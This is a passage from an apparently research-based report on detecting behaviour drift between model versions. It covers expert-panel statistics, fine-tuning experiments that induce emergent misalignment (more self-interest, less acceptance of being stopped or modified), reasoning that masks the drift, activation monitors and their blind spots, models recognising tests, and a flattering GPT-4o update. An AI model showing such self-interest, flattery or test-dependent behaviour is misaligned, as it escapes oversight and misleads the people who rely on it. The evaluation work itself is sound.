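D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same votes were assigned at random. As with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Many researchers rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and draw tentative conclusions if it is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

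Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example that fits two planners comparing ten pairs of memos. They agree on six pairs and disagree on four. Of their 20 votes, 14 go to the old version and 6 to the new. For two people and two options, the formula becomes:

α = 1 − (20 − 1) × 4 / (14 × 6) ≈ 0.095

The planners agreed on 60% of the pairs, but random dealing of the same votes would have produced agreement on about 56%.

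Alpha can also be low when experts agree that the new version is better. Suppose two planners each prefer it on 95 of 100 applications, but none of their five exceptions overlap. They agree on 90 applications, yet alpha is about −0.05 because it measures whether they agree on which applications are exceptions, not whether they prefer the same version overall. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI on medical evidence, reports another statistic, Gwet's AC1, alongside kappa because kappa has the same problem. The office should publish the raw preference rates next to alpha.

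### How much experts disagree

A noise audit gives several professionals the same cases and measures how much their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the method in their book *Noise*. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, one audit at an insurance company found a median difference of 55% between the premiums that underwriters set for identical policies. For example, if one underwriter asks £8,000 and another £14,000, the £6,000 gap is 55% of their £11,000 average. The median difference between claims adjusters' payouts was 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

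Courts have a similar problem. In a study described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average criminal sentence was seven years, and the sentences given by two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

Kahneman and his co-authors divide this variation into two parts. Level noise means that some people are stricter than others across the board. Pattern noise means that people respond differently to particular cases, as when one planner is hard on flood risk and another on changes to historic buildings. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives the relation:

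system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In a side-by-side comparison, level noise largely cancels because a strict planner is strict with both memos. Pattern noise doesn't cancel, and *Noise*, as quoted by Econlib, describes it as the larger of the two.

*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings by 12,649 specialists, who had rated published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. Differences between specialists accounted for 61% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers and journals for 7%. Of the 61%, 11.5 percentage points came from some specialists being more severe than others, and 49.5 from specialists giving different weight to attributes such as technical novelty.

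When Ward and colleagues shuffled the attributes at random, the share due to weighting fell to 0.6%, so the original figure isn't just a product of a flexible statistical model. But the specialists chose which papers to rate, so the papers probably varied less in quality than a random sample would. The specialists also tagged the attributes themselves, so some of the apparent difference in weighting may be a difference in how they used the tags.

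Physicians who check chatbot answers against specific criteria differ little in overall severity. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice from chatbots. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was case-to-case variation, which includes pattern noise and the effects of passing influences such as fatigue. These two sources can't be separated with the available data.

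The physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. They judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so assigning the same judgments to cases at random would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore only about 0.37. OpenAI's analysis, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

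In GDPval, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on whether an AI's work was better than a professional's. This figure is the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where each expert's vote H is 1 for the AI, 0 for the professional and 0.5 for a tie. If votes split evenly and ties were rare, chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.42. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Experts comparing two successive versions of one model may well agree less.

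### When the panel splits

The 58% can be interpreted differently once the office groups the panellists by their questionnaire answers. Ten would accept little flood risk, and the other ten put housing first. The office has sent each of its 100 applications to four panellists, two from each group.

| | Comparisons | New version preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious half | 200 | 160 | 80% |
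| Housing-first half | 200 | 72 | 36% |
| Whole panel | 400 | 232 | 58% |

The 58% figure describes neither half of the panel, and it depends on whom the office recruited. If only one panellist in five had been cautious, the panel would have preferred the new version 45% of the time (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 36), and the old version would have won. The office could not have detected the split from alpha. If panellists' preferences don't depend on the application, alpha is close to zero both for this panel and for one in which each panellist prefers the new version 58% of the time.

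To see why the split matters, suppose a panellist gives weight w_k to each consideration *k*, such as flood safety or housing, and the new memo handles that consideration better or worse by Δ_k. The panellist prefers the new memo if:

Σ_k w_k Δ_k > 0

If the new memo corrects a traffic count and loses nothing elsewhere, anyone who cares about traffic should prefer it, whatever their other priorities. If it gives more attention to floods and less to housing, some people will prefer it and others will prefer the old one, depending on how much they care about each issue. So agreement among people with very different priorities suggests an improvement, while a split that follows their priorities suggests a value shift.

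Well-informed experts do differ in this way. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) recounts Kahneman's comparison of Sunstein, who favours cost-benefit analysis by experts, with the psychologist Paul Slovic, who trusts experts less and the public more. Kahneman called both "eminently sensible". If they disagreed about a memo for this reason, neither would necessarily be mistaken. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) similarly simulates patent examiners who follow the same legal rules but apply different thresholds.

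Agreement can be misleading if the panellists aren't as different as they seem. Perhaps all 20 would get more blame for a flood than for homes that never got built. They would then all prefer a new version that is only more cautious, and mistake a shift in values for an improvement. They might also all prefer the new version's style, or all rely on the same outdated flood map.

**A split can be misleading** if people with different priorities also know different things. The flood engineers may all be in the cautious half, and they may prefer the new version because only they can tell that it reads the flood map correctly. Separate ratings can help to reveal this. Suppose the two halves prefer the new version at these rates:

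| Rating | Cautious half | Housing-first half |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 70% | 68% |
| Reasoning | 61% | 57% |
| Conclusion | 80% | 36% |

Both halves of the panel think the new version's facts are better, but they disagree about what the council should do. Their disagreement doesn't prove that the model's values changed, since a refusal can come from a higher estimate of flood risk with the same threshold for acceptable risk. Even if the new version's estimate of 3% is correct, a panellist who would accept that risk will object to the refusal.

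The office must also split the panel into halves before it sees the votes. Even if all 20 panellists had the same underlying preference of 58%, ranking them by their votes and comparing the top ten with the bottom ten would produce a gap of about 17 percentage points by chance.

### How large the panel must be

For a reliable verdict on a single application, the office needs several experts to read the same pair of memos. If *r* is the chance-corrected agreement between two experts, a standard formula from psychological testing gives the approximate reliability of the average of *k* experts:

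reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The office would need six experts per application to reach 0.8 if they agreed as often as GDPval's experts (0.42), and seven if they agreed as often as HealthBench's (0.37). It would need 16 experts if two successive versions were so similar that agreement fell to 0.2.

The overall preference rate is different, because the office can average over many applications. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that when the score is the number of items each model wins, adding items is better than collecting more ratings of each one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for translations. Rankings were more stable when *n* documents were rated once each than when half as many were rated twice.

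The office also needs enough panellists. If it treats the 400 comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval around 58% runs from 53% to 63%. That is too narrow if the 20 panellists are meant to represent planners in general, because another 20 might include more people who put housing first. Suppose individual preference rates within each half have a standard deviation of 15 points. The interval for the profession then runs from about 45% to 71%, so the panel hasn't shown that planners in general would favour the new version in most comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 58% preference, the office would need nearly 90 panellists, and giving each of them more memos would reduce that number only slightly.

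*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows the same effect. When its simulations accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item on one dataset rose from 40 to 100.

But a panel of 20 is large enough to detect the split. With the same 15-point standard deviation, the 95% interval for the 44-point gap is about 30 to 58 points, and the minimum detectable gap is about 19 points. If each comparison takes an hour, as in GDPval, the panel of 20 needs 400 hours of expert time, compared with about 1,800 hours for the panel of 90.

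### Independent ratings and Delphi rounds

In a Delphi study, experts first answer independently. They then read an anonymous summary of the others' answers and reasons and can revise their own, sometimes over several rounds. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used a face-to-face variant to rate the difficulty of test questions. Three people rated each question, and the group discussed only questions whose ratings differed by two or more levels. The paper reports that this was useful for removing individual mistakes.

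Discussion doesn't always bring experts closer to agreement. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, asked seven experts about the disease risks of releasing the sihek, a kingfisher that is extinct in the wild, on a Pacific atoll. The experts gave numerical estimates, saw one another's estimates anonymously, discussed them online and could then revise their own. The noise, or difference between experts, ranged from 94% to 151% on the same kind of measure used in the insurance audit. After the discussion, it had fallen for 7 of the 20 quantities, risen for 9 and stayed the same for 4. The experts had no formal training in making such estimates, which may have increased the noise in the first round.

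Averaging experts' independent answers can reduce noise without discussion among them. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked ten threats. They disagreed so much that nine of the threats each appeared in at least eight of the ten possible positions, but pooled rankings were more consistent.

The planning office should therefore treat the independent votes as its main result and use a second round to find out why people disagree. If housing-first panellists change their votes after a colleague points out an error in the old memo's flood estimate, part of the split was about facts. If the gap is still 44 points after the panellists have all read each other's reasons, a difference in values is more likely. If the gap closes but nobody can give a new reason, panellists may have conformed.

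Physicians' disagreements on HealthBench give some support for checking first whether facts are missing. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variance, so supplying it would not resolve most of the disagreement.

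### Objections to relying on experts

One objection is that panellists reward style. Votes on public sites, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, make this plausible. *RSI Arena* (2026) found that people preferred longer answers with more formatting, although the effect of length was clear in only one of two voting stages. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that length mattered more than other features of style. Experts may be less easily swayed by style than the public, but it still affects them. In GDPval, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layouts and accuracy raised its win rate by 5 points.

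Besides matching the memos' format, the office can add a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(new ≻ old) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β_new − β_old + γz)])

Here *z* is how much longer the new memo is, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Suppose the new memos are one unit longer on average and γ is 0.25. The new version's advantage of 0.32 then falls to about 0.07, or a win rate of 52% between memos of equal length. The office can estimate γ only if the difference in length varies between pairs. If every new memo is longer by the same amount, the office can't separate the effect of length from that of the version.

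This adjustment can also remove real quality, since one memo may be longer because it covers a risk the other missed. It leaves some other influences on the vote in place. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, warns against reading the remaining preference as "pure skill".

A second objection is that members of a profession share its biases, and a larger panel doesn't help with that. The journal version of *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives the formula:

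mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose planners overestimate flood damage by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, and their individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15. The typical error is about 16 points for one planner and 6 for the average of 20 planners. Adding more planners cannot bring the error below 5. The remedy is to recruit people outside the profession, such as insurers, builders and residents of flooded streets, and to report each group's preferences separately. On questions of value, where there may be no correct figure, planners' priorities can still differ from those of the people who will live with the decision.

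The third objection is that the model may be more capable than the panel. In 2025, GDPval's graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as a professional's or better, and current models are much stronger. Models may also grade at least as consistently as people. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a medical test in which a jury of AI models agreed with clinicians slightly more closely than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43).

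Comparisons between AI graders and human raters can unfairly favour the AI. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that AI graders often appear to match or surpass people when researchers pool the human ratings into a single label. With a matched human baseline, people did better overall on all three of the paper's benchmarks. But agreement with human raters can't show whether a model has noticed something they all missed.

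Experts can judge parts of a memo that is better than one they could write. A planner who would have overlooked a drainage survey can still check that it exists and that the memo quotes it correctly. Being better than the planner at finding surveys also does not give a model more authority than local residents over how much flood risk they should accept.

The objection is strongest for reasoning that the panellists can't follow. If the new version combines several surveys in a way that is correct but unfamiliar, they may mark it down, and a real improvement will look like a decline. The office can let each version answer the panel's written criticisms, then ask the panel to vote again. But a persuasive answer could win votes for a bad argument, so panellists should check any new factual claims before the second vote.

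## Experiments that create a known drift and try to detect it

When a rerun, a set of probes or an expert panel finds no difference between two released versions, either the versions agree or the method is too insensitive to detect the difference. Nobody outside the developer knows how much the model changed, so the result can't be checked. A null test shows only that a method reports no change when there is none. The minimum detectable drift is calculated from the noise in the answers and assumes that the questions respond to the change. If the new version is stricter about flooding and all 100 of the office's test applications are on high ground, the comparison will miss the change no matter how many times the office runs it.

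Researchers can find out what a method detects by changing a model on purpose, in steps, and testing it after each one.

### Kaplan's doses of harmful advice

Kaplan's drift study used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both (trained them further) on 6,000 medical questions. In one training set, every answer was correct. In the others, Kaplan replaced between 1% and 100% of the answers with subtly harmful ones. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the share of harmful answers differed.

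Earlier studies had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Kaplan's test questions therefore had nothing to do with medicine. The main set tested self-interest, with 30 question stems, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't need. Another 30 stems tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 single questions were plainly harmful requests. One type of answer to each question counted as aligned, and drift was the change in the share of aligned answers.

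Kaplan measured drift against the model trained on correct advice, not against the original model, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behaviour. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. Without this control, Kaplan would have attributed both drops to the harmful advice.

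Every model answered every question twice, and comparing the two sets of answers provided a null test for each of 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two sets differed by 0.6 points on average. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The smallest detectable drift depended on how much the model's answers varied. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and 30 stems were enough to detect a drift of about 3 points. The rate was about 85% for Qwen with reasoning off and about 63% for Llama. In those cases, the smallest detectable drift rose to between 6.5 and 11 points, and detecting a 5-point drift would have taken 50 to 140 stems. The AI grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would have helped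 much more than improving the grader.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

| Harmful share of the training answers | Self-interest drift in points: Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
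| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

At 75% harmful, Qwen with reasoning on drifted by about 1 point (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4). The equivalence bound was 2.9 points, so someone who tested only this setting could have reported that the model had hardly changed. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted by 30 points (interval 21 to 40). The reasoning-on bound should be somewhat wider, because Kaplan ran those models on different servers, and results for the unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers.

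Even brief reasoning masked much of the change. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, reasoning limited to 256 tokens (word fragments, here a few sentences' worth) reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the limit cut off most of the reasoning before it was finished. At 100% harmful, reasoning with the same limit reduced the drift from 40 points to 20.

A test result therefore applies only to the reasoning setting the investigator used. If the planning office tests a new version with reasoning on, and a contractor later turns it off to save money, the office has to test again. The result also depends on how the investigator handles unfinished answers. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, a drift of about 4 points was detectable at 75% harmful.

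Turning on reasoning can also change an unmodified model's verdicts on contested questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, three times with reasoning on and three times with it off or at its minimum. The majority verdict differed between the two settings on 1% of scenarios each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these differences are probably sampling noise, since a model's three answers under a single setting disagreed on up to 7 scenarios. Models more often changed the ethical framework they named as their basis, such as utilitarianism, doing so on 9% to 19% of scenarios.

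Models also differ widely in how much they reason when reasoning is on. In Madur's test, Claude averaged 33 tokens per answer and Qwen averaged 2,639. An office that wants to repeat a comparison should record the reasoning budget as well as whether reasoning was on.

### Why reasoning might mask a change

Kaplan considers several explanations, and more than one may be right. The training examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning, so training may have mainly changed how Qwen answers when it doesn't reason. Any reasoning phase, even an empty one, might then move it back toward its old behaviour. To test this, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence. At 75% harmful, the drift fell from 23 points to 15, but the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

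Qwen's own reasoning reduced the drift to 5 points in the same experiment, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter as well. Reasoning may let the developer's original safety training take effect again. Kaplan also checked whether Qwen reached a self-interested position in its reasoning and then wrote an acceptable answer. At 75% harmful, this happened in only 6 of 349 replies.

A ceiling effect may explain part of the reduction in drift. Reasoning raised the share of aligned answers even in the model trained on correct advice, from 88% to 97%, which left less room for a difference to appear. If reasoning had multiplied every model's odds of an aligned answer by the same factor, the 30-point drift would have shrunk to about 12 points. It shrank to about 1 point, so a ceiling effect can't explain all of the reduction.

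Kaplan also tried a finer measure, in which another AI grader scored the replies from 1 to 7. Because the scores were again crowded at the top, with 97% of the control model's replies at 7, this grader found no change at 75% harmful either. An investigator can avoid this problem by choosing questions on which the old version's verdicts are mixed.

### An overall score can miss the change

A preliminary run tested Qwen on seven traits with reasoning on. After training on entirely harmful advice, its overall score changed by only −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4). But its trait scores worsened by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for acceptance of oversight, though the second result was borderline.

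Averaging diluted these changes. If the other five traits had stayed the same and all seven had equal weight, the overall score would have fallen by about 5 points. The width of the interval implies that the run could reliably detect only a fall of at least 7 or 8 points. Similarly, a planning office that reports one approval rate for housing, shops and historic buildings could miss a change that affects only historic buildings.

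Looking at many categories creates a different risk, because the largest change may be partly due to luck. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two traits that had changed most. The self-interest drift was 12 points on the new questions, compared with 18 on the original ones.

### Looking for drift inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for drift in its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they gave the original model five instructions that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They recorded the activations at one layer of the network and took the difference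 between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as the trait's direction:

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

After further training, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved along that direction:

Δs = (h̄_new − h̄_old) · d

Kaplan applied their code to the medical models. Qwen's power-seeking reading rose steadily with the dose and reached 71% of its full shift at 75% harmful, the same percentage as self-interest drift with reasoning off. The internal readings therefore showed a change that did not appear in the answers Qwen gave after reasoning.

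The readings also shifted after harmless training. Training on correct advice did not make Qwen's answers more self-interested, but it caused a shift in the model's power-seeking reading about twice as large as the further shift from adding harmful content. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave readings that differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. A large shift shows that training has changed the model, but an investigator needs a matched harmless run to tell whether the change is harmful.

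Nghiem and colleagues ran such a comparison on four models, using advice about extreme sports that was either dangerous or sensible. Sensible advice moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous advice did, and Qwen 65% as far. After sensible advice, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% after dangerous advice. A monitor that combined all seven readings missed 6.2% of the dangerous saved copies of the models and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

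The monitor depended on earlier training runs whose results the researchers had labelled. It missed every dangerous copy when they applied it to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it. It also gave little early warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm just as the answers became measurably misaligned.

To use this method on planning advice, an investigator would need a direction for a trait such as tolerance of flood risk, and example models known to differ in it. Customers of a commercial model can't use the method because they can't access the activations. Deliberate drift may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on one narrow subject leaves strong traces from which researchers can identify the subject. A provider's update usually covers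 many subjects, so its traces may be harder to interpret.

### Which stage of training moves a model's stance

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' positions on contested topics during training, whereas Kaplan's questions concern traits that nearly everyone wants in a model. The researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions five times, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

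The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, moved the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. On immigration, the smaller Llama model became 38 points more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and was close to its peak neutrality after 9% of the training. When trained on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral.

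These shifts matched the most common stance in each set of training data. Among examples related to the test topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, often because GPT-3.5 had declined to take a position, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a model's stance can change as a side effect of that training.

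The next stage was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changed stances little when they used two popular datasets, but their results varied by method. On climate action, one method raised the probability of support by 27 points, another by 20 and a third by only 1.

The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, in which the better and worse answers usually take a similar position and differ mostly in style. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a simpler variant, raised it by 15 points. PPO, which penalises a model for moving far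 from its starting point, had no effect.

However, PPO sometimes changed a model's stances. When answers opposing progressive economic policies were marked as better, it increased opposition to those policies by 54 points in a model first trained on Alpaca. The paper reports identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model here, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

Some evidence suggests that the first stage also matters most in much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) found that the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, when given only supervised fine-tuning, scored much like the released versions on several safety tests. The tests did not cover contested policy questions, and the researchers do not extend the finding to other model families.

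Training on one contested subject can also change a model's position on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economic answers that leaned either left or right but were factually defensible. The model's positions shifted in the same direction as the training data on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Its score on a mathematics test stayed within 1 point of the original, so an accuracy benchmark of that kind would not have detected the drift.

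### From undisputed answers to planning advice

Kaplan kept only questions whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. The warehouse question has no such answer, so applying the results to planning advice is an inference. The statistical methods should carry over, but the 3-point sensitivity probably won't, because it depended on a model that gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time. On finely balanced applications, a version will behave more like Llama, for which the smallest detectable drift with 30 stems was about 8 to 11 points.

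Whether reasoning would mask a change in planning advice depends on why it masked the change in Qwen. If safety training was responsible, the masking may be weaker for planning advice, because developers probably train models harder to accept being shut down than to take a particular view of flood risk. If the training examples' lack of reasoning was responsible, masking could occur on any subject, but perhaps not after an update whose training includes reasoning. Kaplan did not test any provider's update. Both models were small, and most doses had only one training run.

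The doses also don't measure drift directly. Kaplan knew what share of the training answers was harmful, but not how far that should have moved the model's behaviour. The 30-point figure comes from the same test whose sensitivity was in question, though it is more convincing because the medical answers and the internal readings also rose with the dose.

An office with an open model could run a similar experiment on a contested judgment. It would train one copy of the model on memos that accept a yearly flood risk of up to 5%. It would train each of the other copies on a set of memos about the same facts, with a larger share applying a 2% limit in each successive set. The office would then run its 100 applications through every copy to find how large that share must be before it can detect a fall in approvals.

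### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments assume that a model answers test questions as it would answer real ones. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test transcript as more test-like 89% of the time, and the weakest models would do so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested was the best at distinguishing tests from real use.

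Test recognition is a particular problem when comparing versions. Suppose the old and new versions both approve 60% of real applications, but the new one recognises the office's test files more often and approves fewer of those it recognises. The test will then show a drift that is absent from real applications. Recognition could also hide a real change.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. They did not measure whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kaplan cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another in which researchers trained a model to act differently during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being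 tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Two AI graders rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not show more or less drift than the others. The condition in which models most often mentioned being tested (on 75% of questions) put 100 harmful medical answers into the prompt instead of the training data, and it produced no detectable drift. These checks make it less likely that models distorted Kaplan's results by recognizing the test, but they don't cover a model that deliberately hides a change.

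The planning office has an advantage here because it can use real applications as test questions and send them in the same format and through the same software as everyday requests. It should avoid adding anything that only a test would contain, such as an instruction to answer in one word.

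## What audits of released versions have found

Audits of released versions have mostly looked at political opinions, moral values and flattery rather than planning advice. Their results range from almost no change between versions to a complete reversal.

### Willingness to take a position

Chen and colleagues published an audit in 2023 that many later audits cite. They sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.1 and without adding a system prompt. Most of their tasks had correct answers, but one used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls, such as whether the United States will become less important in the world.

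GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March and only 22.1% in June. When asked about America's importance, the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering almost every question, but 27% of its answers changed. Its March and June versions had the self-disagreement rates mentioned earlier, 2.8% and 7.0%. Subtracting the average of those rates from 27% leaves an excess churn of about 22 points, so sampling noise explains little of the change.

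Only the GPT-3.5 result is evidence of changed opinions. In June, GPT-4 gave no opinion on most questions, so most of its March answers had no later opinion to compare with.

Critics objected that the study confused behaviour with capability, since a model may stop doing something it can still do. For example, in the study's programming test, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52% of the March version's programs and 70% of the June version's passed. In another test, the share of answers in which GPT-4 followed an instruction to give a yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the word.

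The objection matters less for advice, because users receive only the advice the model gives, whatever else it could have said. But it limits what an auditor can conclude, because a new version that stops making planning recommendations may still weigh flood risk exactly as the old one did.

A more recent audit also found growing caution. *Changing Tunes* put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral but hedged more over time. Their answers also moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out.

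### A harmful update that passed its tests

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is unusual because the developer explains what went wrong, which outside auditors can usually only guess. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically identify flattery as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, so it had no flattery score to weigh against the good results from its automated evaluations and user trial.

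OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to this, because people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

That may also explain why the user trial did not reveal the problem. If people like being flattered, a model trained to flatter them will score well in a trial that measures how much they like its answers. A planning office would make a similar mistake if it judged a new version only by how satisfied applicants were with the memos it wrote.

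OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the numerical results were good. OpenAI wrote this account itself, within days of the withdrawal, so its explanation of the cause is provisional. The account is still good evidence that a large change in advice can get past both benchmarks and a user trial.

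### One name, changing behaviour

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers tried each of 14 opening messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in the ordinary chat interface. Two research assistants and an AI grader scored every reply for four desirable behaviours, such as pushing back, and four undesirable ones, such as reinforcing a delusion.

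They then compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark that used the same 14 openings. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much undesirable behaviour as desirable behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

The tests used "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias, so OpenAI could change the model behind it. Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample, and a different team ran the August test. But both rounds also tested GPT-4o, and its results were about the same. If a change in the simulated user or the grading had caused the reversal, it would probably have affected GPT-4o as well.

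*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each time, they rated 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5 for long-term effect on the US population, and 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5.

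Most of the judgments were steady. Two runs on the same day differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 points per action for the Claude models and Gemini. Runs 25 days apart differed by about 0.5 to 0.6, probably in part because the order of the items changed daily. Chatbots from different companies differed from each other by more than this on a single day. But Vasilyev also found three abrupt changes.

| Chatbot | Dates in 2026 | What a user could notice | What changed in the judgments |
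|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | A later knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it | Average reform score fell from 3.67 to 3.41 |
| Mistral | From 27 September | A renamed option, and a missing one the next day | Average size of action scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50; confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Nothing | Average size of action scores fell from about 2.8 to 2.0; many more scores of zero |

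The Mistral change probably happened because the company was moving its users to a new product at the time. The Sonnet change closely tracked the model's reported knowledge cutoff. For one day in the middle of the episode, Sonnet reported its usual cutoff, and both the length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal.

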